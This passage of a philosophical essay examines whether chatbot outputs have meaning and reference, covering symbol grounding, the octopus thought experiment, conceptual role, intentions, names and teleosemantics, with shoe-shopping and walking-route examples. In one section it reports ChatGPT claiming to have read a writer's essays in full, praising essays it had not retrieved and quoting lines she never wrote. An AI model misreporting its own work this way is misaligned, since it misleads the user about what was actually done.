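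Harnad proposed to ground the first words in the senses. A machine would form iconic representations, which copy the shapes that objects cast on its sensors. With these it could tell two shoes apart or judge how alike they are, but it could not recognise both as shoes, because there are endlessly many such shapes and those of shoes blend into those of slippers and boots. To do that, it would need categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things it might confuse with them. The names of these categories would be the basic symbols, which the machine could combine to describe everything else. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the features.

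Harnad disagreed with the many contemporaries who thought that a symbol-manipulating program would refer to things as soon as engineers plugged in some peripheral devices. He argued that they had left out nearly all the work, which is picking out the things that a symbol covers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that Harnad's own proposal succeeds. Tying the word "horse" to a sensory representation only connects one representation to another, and doesn't explain how the sensory one comes to be about horses. They imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to continue these recordings much as a language model is trained to continue text. The network's words would have rich connections to sights, sounds and movements, but like a language model, it would have learned entirely from records of other people's dealings with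 the world. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard that as a difference of degree.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the dictionary argument to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It has never seen a coconut, a tree or anything else the islanders talk about.

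Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus could keep up small talk but would fail when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult or fend off a bear. This prediction has not held up for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible replies to such questions, and present-day chatbots routinely handle unfamiliar practical requests.

Statistical patterns in text still influence a chatbot's output. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13 per cent when it was unlikely. Someone who understood the cipher would show a much smaller gap. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, though they still handle likely sentences more easily.

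Better answers do not refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the argument, the octopus can do so well that the islanders never notice the change, but the signals for "coconut" would still seem to get all their meaning from the islanders. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers who replied agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

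The octopus's ignorance of coconuts may matter less than it seems. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because they learned the word from others whose use of it goes back to people who had encountered it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training text puts a language model at the end of a similar chain.

### When the walker moves and the price changes

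The octopus had only its cable, but a chatbot that gives directions may also have the user's position. Her phone calculates this from the timing of satellite signals, and an app adds the coordinates to the model's input. When she crosses the bridge, the coordinates change, and so does the route. A new price in the catalogue should likewise change what the chatbot says about the shoe.

The chatbot can also act in a small way by sending a query to the map service, which returns an error message if the chatbot has garbled the code for a place. *Agentic Large Language Models* argues that such feedback weakens the octopus argument, whose premise was that the learner only overhears. But this feedback is mostly text, and it does not change the model's weights unless engineers later use it for training. There is no known test of whether acting on the world changes what goes on inside a model.

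A signal can depend causally on something without being about it. Smoke from a forest fire carries information about the fire, but the smoke isn't about anything. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, most theories of content add that a system must use a signal because of the information it carries. The chatbot does this when it uses GPS coordinates to choose a route. The signal must also be able to misrepresent, which requires a standard it can fail to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for that standard in a system's history and think that training on human feedback can provide it.

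The standard for judging a GPS receiver's reading is easy to find, because engineers designed the receiver to report where it is. If satellite signals bounce off tall buildings and the receiver places a walker on the wrong bank of a river, it has failed at its job and its reading is false. The reading is about the walker's position in the same way that a thermometer's reading is about the temperature. This is derived intentionality, which comes from the people who designed the device and those who agreed on the coordinate system it uses.

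The price has a different source. Someone working for the merchant decided on $89, and that decision largely made it the price. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "epistemic grounding" for what Google calls grounding in a database. They argue that it merely postpones the problem, since the database entries must also get their meaning from somewhere. In a shoe catalogue, the entries clearly get it from merchants.

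The GPS reading is different. Nobody at Google or the phone company ever thought that this woman was standing at the south end of this bridge. Her location determined the numbers, although people had chosen the format of the coordinates. A chatbot with a sensor can therefore tell a user something true that no one has ever thought or written down.

It does not follow that the model itself refers to the bridge. Suppose a clerk copies figures from a ship's depth sounder into a log without knowing what they measure. His entries are about the depth of the water, but he has no thoughts about the water, and the reference belongs to the instrument and the log. If he could tell from the figures that the ship was about to run aground, and shouted a warning, it would be odd to call him a mere copyist. A chatbot behaves more like the clerk who shouts the warning. It combines the coordinates with street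 names, a distance and the user's remark that she is pushing a pram, and it suggests the route without steps. However, this ability comes from its training rather than from the satellites.

If someone gave the model coordinates in Leeds for a walker who is in Lisbon, it would direct her through Leeds. This error does not show that the numbers mean nothing to the model, though Searle might take it that way. A person in Lisbon whose headset showed live pictures of Leeds would make the same mistake, and she certainly has thoughts about where she is.

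Thousands of people in different towns may type "How do I walk to the station from here?" Because the words are the same each time, no amount of pretraining could determine which station a given user wants, but the user's GPS coordinates can. A sensor can thus determine which station an answer is about, provided that something else makes it an answer about stations.

Adding a body would not change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that the robot carries out. Although the robot handles real apples, its successes and failures never altered the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body contributed nothing to what the model's words refer to. A chatbot that gives walking directions is in much the same position, except that the user carries out the steps.

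### Postage stamps made of glass

If sensors do not give the model's word "bridge" its meaning, perhaps the word's relations to other words do. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the octopus argument wrongly assumes that a word has to get its meaning from what it refers to. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to it, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there has presumably never been one.

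They argue that even words for ordinary objects work this way. A country could make its postage stamps of clear glass, print them too small to see, or sell them only as codes, and intelligent ants might use scents. People would recognise all of these as stamps because they know roughly what a stamp does: someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the post office will deliver the letter. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which for a stamp include payment, letter and delivery.

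"Wide fitting" suits such a treatment well. It is connected with feet, sizes, blisters, bunions, and the advice to try shoes on in the afternoon, when feet have swollen. A model trained on enough writing by runners could learn these connections even though it has no feet. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can reveal them because people's concepts shaped the text, much as the moon's recorded movements reveal gravity because gravity produced them.

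Some of the best evidence comes from several groups' comparisons of colour words in language models with colours as people see them. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that words for similar colours lie close together inside models trained only on text, in an arrangement that partly matches human colour perception. In another experiment, researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the numbers that screens use to display them, and it then gave good estimates of the numbers for other names. A model that has never received an image may therefore have learned that teal is nearer to turquoise than to maroon, which is useful for recommending shoes.

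Piantadosi and Hill regard reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others. They grant that the octopus lacks some of what people know about coconuts, such as what coconuts look like. They expect images and experience of acting to enrich a model's concepts, just as learning that water is H2O enriched people's concept of water, which already had meaning.

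Conceptual role theory faces a difficulty because the same relations can hold among different things. Two towns could have identical street plans, each with a station north of a river and one bridge. Every sentence about how the station, river and bridge are related would be true of both towns, so these relations cannot determine which town a speaker is talking about. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally consistent, and that something outside a network has to connect it to the actual world. They make an exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in how they combine with other expressions.

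A GPS reading would distinguish the two towns. Conceptual roles and sensors might therefore each supply what the other lacks. Training on text would give the model a general concept of a bridge, and the coordinates would select a particular one. This seems the most promising form of the robot reply for present-day chatbots, and it is better than the version Searle discussed, which attached a camera to a program like Schank's.

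### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reject both halves of this proposal. They argue that language models get round the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text written by people who had already connected their words with the world.

They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, a person consults reliable material and interprets it. On the model's route, she types a prompt, the model produces a string of text, and she has to interpret that text to get a claim from it. People also have direct experience of the world, which the diagram shows as a separate arrow that the model lacks.

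This comparison gives a definition of hallucination. Let h be the user's situation, P_human(h) the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from the reliable material, and P_AI(h) the set of claims a reader gets from the model's output. The output is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that the material supports every claim in it. Otherwise, the chatbot is hallucinating. Suppose the catalogue lists a shoe as wide and priced at $89. If the chatbot adds that the shoe is waterproof, it is hallucinating, even if the claim happens to be true. If the merchant has raised the price and the catalogue is out of date, a chatbot that answers "$89" is wrong but not hallucinating, because a careful person reading the same catalogue would have given the same answer.

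The same mathematics shows why a GPS reading is valuable. When many situations could lead to the same prompt, the only claims that are safe in all of them are those in the intersection of the sets P_human(h). Someone in any town in the country could type "How do I walk to the station from here?", so almost nothing is left in the intersection. Adding coordinates to the prompt rules out nearly all the other situations and leaves a usable route.

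Floridi and colleagues nevertheless deny that this is grounding. They treat search results, database entries, images and robot sensor readings as more content for the model to process. A photograph of a coffee cup, they say, is a representation that people made with a device, so a model that links it to the word "cup" has linked two representations. They agree with Piantadosi and Hill that models capture systematic relations between concepts, but deny that such relations amount to human meaning. They argue that human concepts have their roles because people also see and handle things and have to give reasons for what they say.

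The argument is convincing in part, because a model learned what coordinates are from text that people wrote, so its use of a GPS reading does depend on their understanding. The treatment of sensors is much less convincing. *A Categorical Analysis* defines content as text with human authors, but a GPS reading has no author. If the objection is that a sensor delivers only a representation, it also applies to people, since the optic nerve delivers electrical pulses rather than objects. Floridi and colleagues answer that human perception is experience, which is richer than any processing of sensor data. But then the relevant difference is experience, and it doesn't matter who made the data. They also acknowledge that it is contentious whether a future machine with sufficiently sophisticated senses and movement could achieve grounding.

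### Do models use the images they receive?

A shopper can now photograph her trainers and ask a chatbot for something similar, and a walker can send it a picture of the junction in front of her. The image can connect the chatbot's answer to the trainers or the junction only if the answer depends on the image. Researchers can check this by degrading or removing the image and seeing whether the answer changes.

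A camera image often changes a chatbot's answer less than it should. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan (2026) found that openly available vision-language models, which take both images and text, lost very little accuracy on a widely used test of hallucination when a substantial part of the image data was deleted. In further experiments, Lan blurred or covered parts of pictures, reworded the questions and allowed more possible answers. The models did use the images, but losing fine detail affected them less than their scores would suggest.

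*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open models without the images and found that they relied heavily on cues in the wording of the questions. Early collections of questions about pictures contained many that anyone could answer without looking, and a 2024 audit found that this was still true of a substantial share of the questions in popular tests. The 2026 paper did not repeat the experiment without images on the leading commercial models, which did better than the open ones on questions that required the picture, so how much those models guess is unknown.

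Other experiments show a real connection between words and scenes. Floridi and colleagues describe work by Wu and colleagues (2025), who kept information about a scene separate from ordinary text and measured how strongly a model expected a word. When the scene matched the word, the model expected it more strongly than word associations in text could explain. The researchers traced the effect to particular components in the network's middle layers, which carried information from the scene to the point where the model predicts the word. Disabling some of these components made the model's predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues consider this a more elaborate way around the grounding problem, but the robot reply requires just this kind of dependence of words on scenes.

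Vision-language models are weak at spatial relations, which matter more for walking routes than for shoes. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in 2023 these models had trouble with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and that an extensive study in 2026 found many of the known problems remained. Models may also fail to apply what they learn from pictures to text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) found that vision-language models do not use their visual representations when they work on text, although further training on a model's own outputs can help. A model could thus have learned from thousands of photographs what a wide toe box looks like, but not use that knowledge when a shopper types a question without attaching a picture.

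## Can a chatbot's sentences have meaning if the chatbot has no mind?

A chatbot that has never been given a picture of a street can still write "Turn left at the bank." A walker who reads this will look for a financial bank or, if her route follows a river, the riverbank. She assumes the sentence means something, although nobody chose its words the way an engineer chooses the words on a road sign. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that, strictly speaking, such sentences mean nothing.

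### The case for meaninglessness

One argument holds that a language model's words have no literal meaning. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion, according to this argument, only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and language models have no such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They think most people would judge that she has said something false. Her hearers could easily have taken her to mean a cricket bat, which would have made her remark true, so what she said must depend on what she had in mind. Pronouns and words like "tall" seem to depend on the speaker in the same way. A boy of 130 centimetres is tall for a five-year-old but not for a human being, so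 whether it is true to call him "tall" seems to depend on which comparison the speaker has in mind.

On this view, even unambiguous words need intentions, because marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and infinitely many possible languages could use them differently. Speakers rely on conventions to fix one meaning, but conventions differ between communities. Many British speakers call canvas gym shoes "pumps", while Americans use the word for women's dress shoes. When a shop assistant says that the pumps are on sale, her intention settles which convention she is following. She can't mean whatever she likes, since she needs some reason to expect her hearers to understand her. But she doesn't have to think about conventions, because her intention can be implicit. It is enough that her thought about a certain kind of shoe explains why she spoke as she did.

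The second premise rests on how language models process text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common strings of characters and sometimes only fragments of words, and gives each a number. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this discards information about meaning, because "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. The network works only on numbers, and engineers have trained networks of the same general design on proteins and brain scans. A model therefore has no way of knowing that its numbers stand for words. Since engineers train it to predict tokens, any intentions it had would be intentions to predict tokens.

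They compare a model with a New Yorker who tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She understands both names, remembers that the F train runs from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, near the university, and says so because she believes it. They say a model that produces the same sentence has no memories of either place. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one partly at random and repeats the process. Any other wording she might have chosen would have expressed the same belief, whereas the model's alternative answers might contradict one another.

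Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots still seem to make sense, and are so useful, because readers supply what they call ersatz meaning. If ants happened to trace an English sentence in the sand, a passer-by would read it automatically, even if she knew that ants had made it. She would in effect be pretending that a competent speaker had written it. Readers of chatbots do the same, and they choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot answers that bats can, she takes "bats" to mean the animals, because an answer about cricket bats would be irrelevant and false. In the same way, a walker could reach the station by treating meaningless marks as directions.

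This explains well enough why chatbots are useful, but it makes their errors hard to describe. If nothing on the screen means that the shoe costs $89, the chatbot has not got the price wrong. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised essays it had not retrieved, claimed to have read every word and quoted lines she had never written. Calling these statements false, or the quotations hallucinations, assumes that the sentences have content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say instead that the sentences would have been false if a person had written them. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome and also think the first premise is untrue of human beings.

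### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić describe a quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. She loses the point because what she said is false, yet she had no intention of saying anything about rats. In another of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then tests the patient, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. This example is weaker, since the doctor did intend those words for somebody, but the slip of the tongue is a problem for anyone who thinks that a word needs an intention behind it.

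Stone and Stojnić explain the slip with psychologists' models of speech. An idea activates several related entries in the speaker's mental dictionary, and the most active entry is selected, which is occasionally the wrong one. They hold that the word a speaker produces depends on which entry is selected, and that an entry belongs to a particular word because of a chain of uses leading back to that word's origin. English has two words spelled "racket", for example. The one for sports equipment came through French from Arabic, and the one for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. This account also gives the right result for the woman at the window, because the entry selected was the one for the animal. Her case can't show whether intention or selection matters, because the two coincide, as they usually do. The slip is evidence for selection because there the two differ.

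A language model would then produce real words if it selects words and not just strings of characters. "Bat" always enters the network as the same number, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye rightly say, but the network's layers then adjust each token's representation to fit the surrounding text. During training, the representation of "racket" shifts in one direction when the word occurs near "tennis" and "serve", and in another when it occurs near "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite studies from 2019 and 2021 that found separate representations for different senses of a word in BERT, an early language model.

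These findings undermine the argument from tokens, though they don't show that a model has intentions. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only very modest implicit intentions. If a model has different internal states for riverbanks and high-street banks, and one of these leads it to write "bank", it already has much of what they ask for. They could still deny that either state is about banks.

Stone and Stojnić say that once a speaker or a machine has selected a word, the word has its conventional meaning. They compare chatbots with chess programs, whose outputs count as moves in chess although the programs do not intend to follow any rules. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports a similar point from the philosopher Emma Borg, who argued in 2008 that intentions might explain how a convention began without having to accompany every later use. Somebody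 presumably once intended "wide fitting" to describe a shoe, but a shop assistant who reads the words off a box needn't form that intention again. If this is right, a chatbot's sentences could get their meaning from convention even if the chatbot had no original intentionality. They would lack that meaning only if, like the ants' trail, they were not uses of the convention.

Pronouns are harder, because no convention fixes whom "she" refers to. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse play a larger part in fixing this than people realise. They give the example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find this odd, as if the speaker had mistakenly called Reagan "her", even though Thatcher would fit. It still seems odd after the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher, so her intention doesn't determine whom the pronoun refers to.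 The parallel structure of the two clauses seems to determine it instead.

But some sentences have more than one structure. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if she was doing something similar to what Phil did. Something has to determine which structure a chatbot's sentence has. The obvious candidate is the processing that produced the sentence, but the studies of BERT don't show whether it does, because they are about the senses of single words.

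Stone and Stojnić deliberately set a low standard. Wind and waves fail it because they don't select words, but a crude program that found relevant passages and joined them together would pass. Stone and Stojnić also distinguish what the sentence means from whether the chatbot itself means anything by it.

### Names that come with a history

Proper names show most clearly how little a speaker needs to know to refer to someone. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) imagine a student, Luke, who reads a one-sentence article that wrongly says Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. He texts this to a friend. Gödel proved it, so the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His message is still a false claim about Peano, not a true one about Gödel.

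Externalists such as Saul Kripke explain how Luke's use of the name refers to Peano by a chain of earlier uses that leads back to him, and they would explain the case of enriched uranium the same way. Ants that traced the same sentence would have no such connection to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model trained on Luke's article is more like Luke than like the ants, because people had already used the words in its training text to refer to things. They don't claim to have proved that the model's words refer. They think that depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, and they find the usual reasons for excluding it unconvincing.

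Kripke thought that at each link in the chain, the person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Otherwise, someone who named her pet aardvark Napoleon would be talking about the emperor whenever she used the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on this requirement. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very slight, since few speakers could describe it, and that nobody has shown that models lack it.

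Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have no mental states like ours but argues that the names they use can still refer. People keep a name's reference constant by intending to. In Koch's view, a model's design can replace that intention, because engineers built the model to use words as its training texts use them. He extends the argument to words for kinds of things. On his account, if a random letter generator happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher," the name would not refer to Kripke, because the generator lacks that design. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that Koch's appeal to causal theories of reference is needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin. Koch has since defended the causal approach.

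Names with several bearers are a problem for any account of this kind. "Waterloo" is a battle, a town in Belgium and a railway station in London, and all three appear in the training text. If a chatbot writes "Waterloo is twelve minutes away", the history of the word in that text does not determine which one it has named. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If a name referred to the main source of the information the model associates with it, the chatbot might be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali.

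The objection is less serious if the user's words count as part of the history. The walker typed "Waterloo" because she wanted a train, and the chatbot's "Waterloo" comes from her use of the word as well as from the training text. The customer's name likewise comes from his bank's records. But when a chatbot introduces an ambiguous name unprompted, no such link exists.

### What the designers wanted

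Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks that Koch misunderstands how language models are trained. A model uses people's posts only as evidence of which words tend to follow which, just as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it would make no difference what Kant meant by his sentences. Wheeler concludes that the model is not a link in anyone's chain of communication.

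Wheeler nevertheless believes that the model's sentences are true or false, because its designers set out to build something that gives true and relevant answers and they succeeded. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it intends nothing. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, where a bank sends automatic messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The "$89" in a shoe recommendation is much like this, because engineers built the system to pass on the merchant's price.

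On this view, a model with exactly the same weights that came into being by accident would produce no truths, because nobody would have designed it or trained it on human writing. Wheeler draws on Donald Davidson's story in which lightning turns a swamp into a perfect copy of Davidson, and the copy's words mean nothing because they have no history.

Wheeler's criticism of Koch is too strong. Counting the "ands" in Kant's writing wouldn't enable anyone to answer questions about Kant, whereas Wheeler says that training gives a model an implicit semantics and conception of the world. His evidence includes ChatGPT's statements about how it works, but he treats these as summaries of published documents, so they add little to the documents.

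The appeal to designers also has a problem. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine two teams that build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to use as a chatbot. It would be odd if identical sentences had meaning only when the second team's model produced them. Stone and Stojnić add that engineers never decided what a chatbot's words would refer to. The bank's programmers knew that a customer's name would go after "Message for", but no one at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT would write "those pieces" or that the phrase would refer to Guinzburg's essays.

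Wheeler could reply that the makers' general intention is enough to give a chatbot's sentences meaning, just as a thermometer's reading has meaning even if nobody has ever thought about that temperature. But a thermometer's maker knows which reading goes with which temperature, while the makers of a language model have no comparable rule for its sentences. Their intentions therefore explain the meaning of a price the chatbot has copied much better than the meaning of its description of how a shoe feels on a long run.

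### Runners, readers and the name of a shoe

Most of what a chatbot could write about how a shoe feels comes from people who have worn it. Grindrod draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans to explain how the chatbot might depend on these people and still use the shoe's name properly. Evans held that a community shares a body of information about anything it has a name for, and that some of this information may be false. Producers deal with the thing directly, can recognise it and add to the information, while consumers only take the information in. The staff who fit a running shoe and the runners who wear it are producers. A shopper who has only read reviews is a consumer, but she still refers to the shoe when she asks for it by name, just as everyone alive today can refer to Aristotle despite being only a consumer of information about him.

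Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. They have evidently stored the information that goes with many names, since they can rephrase it and answer further questions about it. Even models not trained specifically for the task have done well at recognising whether a name in a sentence belongs to a person or an organisation. On this account, a name's meaning comes from the community's practice, which exists only because someone has dealt with the thing named. A model can use the name only if it has absorbed that practice.

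Evans required speakers to show an intention to take part in a particular practice, mainly so that a name with several bearers would refer to only one of them. Grindrod drops this requirement and mentions a proposal that later conversation can determine what a word referred to. On this proposal, the chatbot's "Waterloo" might refer to the station because the walker then asks about platforms. This is hard to accept as a general solution, because the walker may put her phone away without replying, and the directions she received surely meant something before then.

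Grindrod also draws on the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who treats words as tools that people keep copying because they work. Speakers keep saying "left" and hearers keep turning left because this suits both. Millikan calls this a stabilizing function. An occurrence of "left" has its meaning if that function helps explain why the word appeared again, and no particular mental state has to accompany it. By this test, the ants' "left" has no meaning because it would be a coincidence. Grindrod argues that a language model's "left" does have meaning, because the model writes the word where people have written it, and people wrote it there because it got others to turn left.

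Grindrod wants to deny that the output of a very simple program, one that chooses each word based only on the previous word, has meaning. He says that the program's statistics are too shallow to reflect why people use words. Yet the program's "left" also exists because people found the word useful, so it is not obvious why Millikan's theory should exclude it. Such a program seems to differ from a chatbot less in its individual words than in how they are combined into a sentence.

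### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald call the view that they are nothing more than this "bibliotechnism". If this view is right, a model's sentences can have only derivative meaning, which they get from words written by beings with beliefs, desires and intentions. Central to Lederman and Mahowald's defence of the comparison with libraries is the difference between a library, which passes on what authors have written, and a librarian, who can tell a visitor something new.

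Copies have derivative meaning. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blew into a faulty photocopier, the copies would still be about Shakespeare, though nobody had meant to make them. But a chatbot's sentences are often new, and it is less clear how a new sentence could inherit its meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald begin with a program that copies single words at random from human writing. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result would be a row of words and not a sentence. They then consider a program that takes that sentence from a book and replaces the name with another. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original.

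Grammatical structure alone doesn't give a sentence meaning. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. One proposal is that a model must also be causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. Language models seem to meet this condition, since they produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text and would very probably produce gibberish after training on gibberish. A chatbot could therefore write a new, meaningful sentence about a wide shoe and wet cobblestones. Its words would get their meanings from earlier uses, and the sentence as a whole would make sense because the training text did.

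Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English.

This objection would also imply that photocopies have no meaning, since a photocopier would make the same marks if the original came from that community. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. A copy of an English page is in English because of where the page came from, even though the photocopier can't tell the two languages apart. The same can be true of the model, provided that its new sentences are as intelligible in their language as the old ones were. The library comparison is therefore a good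 explanation of how most of what chatbots write about products and directions has meaning.

### A route called the Lantern Walk

Lederman and Mahowald think the comparison fails for new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably no one had used it for him before. In a second task, the model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so the things named are new too.

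A chatbot that gives directions can easily produce a case of the second kind. Suppose a user asks for an evening walk from the station that avoids steps and passes a bakery. The chatbot suggests a loop over the bridge, along Mill Lane and back past the church, and adds, "Let's call it the Lantern Walk." The user asks whether the Lantern Walk is well lit, and the chatbot answers. "Bridge" and "church" have long histories of use, but no one had called this loop the Lantern Walk before, and quite possibly no one had thought of it as a single walk. If the name refers to the loop, that reference does not come from earlier uses of the name.

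Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which the reference might still come from people. The raters who provided human feedback may have supplied it, but models without that training can probably coin names too. The designers' general intentions might supply it, but this raises the problem of the two teams with identical models again. The user might have intended the name the chatbot coined to refer to whatever the chatbot described, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a random program had happened to type the same request. Lederman and Mahowald find the fourth option the most promising, which is that readers make the name refer by understanding it. But readers can equally well understand words formed by wind in sand, which don't refer to anything.

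They conclude that the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to that route. On some theories of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Anyone who gives such theories some credence should take new names as evidence that models have intentions.

Stone and Stojnić reject the inference to intentions. Suppose a friend plays the Marion Starlight game with the politician Paul Barras in mind but misremembers the history and describes Robespierre. They say her text is about Robespierre, not Barras. On their account, a new name gets its reference from the circumstances in which it enters the conversation and from the rules for interpreting the sentences that introduce it.

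This seems right for the Lantern Walk. The chatbot described the loop in words that already had meanings, and "let's call it" is a conventional way to name something just described. The name can therefore depend on how people had used other words, even though nobody had used the name itself. Route planners already label their suggestions "Route 1" and "Route 2", and few people would say the planners intend anything by it. Programmers planned those labels, and nobody planned "the Lantern Walk", but the convention for introducing names existed before the chatbot used it.

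The example does pose a problem for Grindrod's claim that models are only ever consumers of names. The chatbot started this practice, and the user joined it. Once she has walked the loop and told a friend that the Lantern Walk is muddy by the church, she is a producer in Evans's sense, and the chain of uses leads back through her to the chatbot.

The case is harder when the chatbot makes a mistake. Suppose its text sends the walker along Mill Lane, but the line on its map follows the towpath on the other side of the river. If a friend had made this mistake, the walker could ask which route she meant. Stone and Stojnić would look to the words and the map, but these conflict. Either "the Lantern Walk" has no definite reference until somebody decides which route it names, or something inside the model already determines this.

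## Can training give a chatbot's internal states a content that no user assigned?

If something inside a chatbot determines which path "the Lantern Walk" names, no one designed it. Engineers chose a procedure for adjusting the network's weights, and that procedure produced the network's internal states. According to teleosemantic theories, a history like this could make a state be about something, because a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on why evolution or learning preserved the mechanism that produces the state.

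### Why a frog can be wrong about a fly

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that fly past, and a certain pattern of brain activity triggers the snap. In the frog's ancestors, this pattern usually occurred when a fly was near. Frogs whose brains produced the pattern at those moments ate well and left more offspring, who inherited the mechanism. Frogs have the mechanism today because its activity used to match the presence of flies. Its function is therefore to produce the pattern when a fly is near, and the pattern represents a fly. If a child flicks a pellet past the frog and the frog snaps, the mechanism has failed to perform its function, and the pattern misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

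This explanation relies on the biological idea of a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland, whose function is to secrete melatonin even if it malfunctions and cannot do so. What the gland is supposed to do, in a non-moral sense, depends on what earlier glands did that helped animals survive and reproduce.

Purely causal theories cannot explain the frog's mistake or an out-of-date price on a shopper's screen. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a brain state that normally occurs when someone sees a dog but also occurs when she sees a horse in poor light. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked why such a state represents dogs rather than "dogs or badly lit horses", and called this the disjunction problem. According to teleosemantics, the state represents dogs if its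 response to dogs, and not to horses, explains why she has it.

Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics distinguishes the producer of a sign from its consumer, which is whatever acts on the sign. Some monkeys run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. *Teleosemantics* explains that the calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes because the listeners' responses help them survive when those predators are near. Fred Dretske held that an animal's states can acquire functions through conditioning during its own life. Nicholas Shea recognises three sources of function: natural selection, a contribution to one organism's survival, and learning from feedback. He uses these "task functions" to identify which of a system's outputs count as successes. Learning from feedback is the source most relevant to chatbots, which have no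 biological ancestors.

Leaving aside the differences between these versions, a state R of a system represents a condition C if:

1. R carries information about C, perhaps through a long chain of causes;
2. the system uses R to guide what it does; and
3. evolution or learning preserved R, or the mechanism that produces it, because R's matching C contributed to success.

R misrepresents when it occurs and C does not hold.

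### The two training objectives

In pretraining, engineers adjust a model's weights to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

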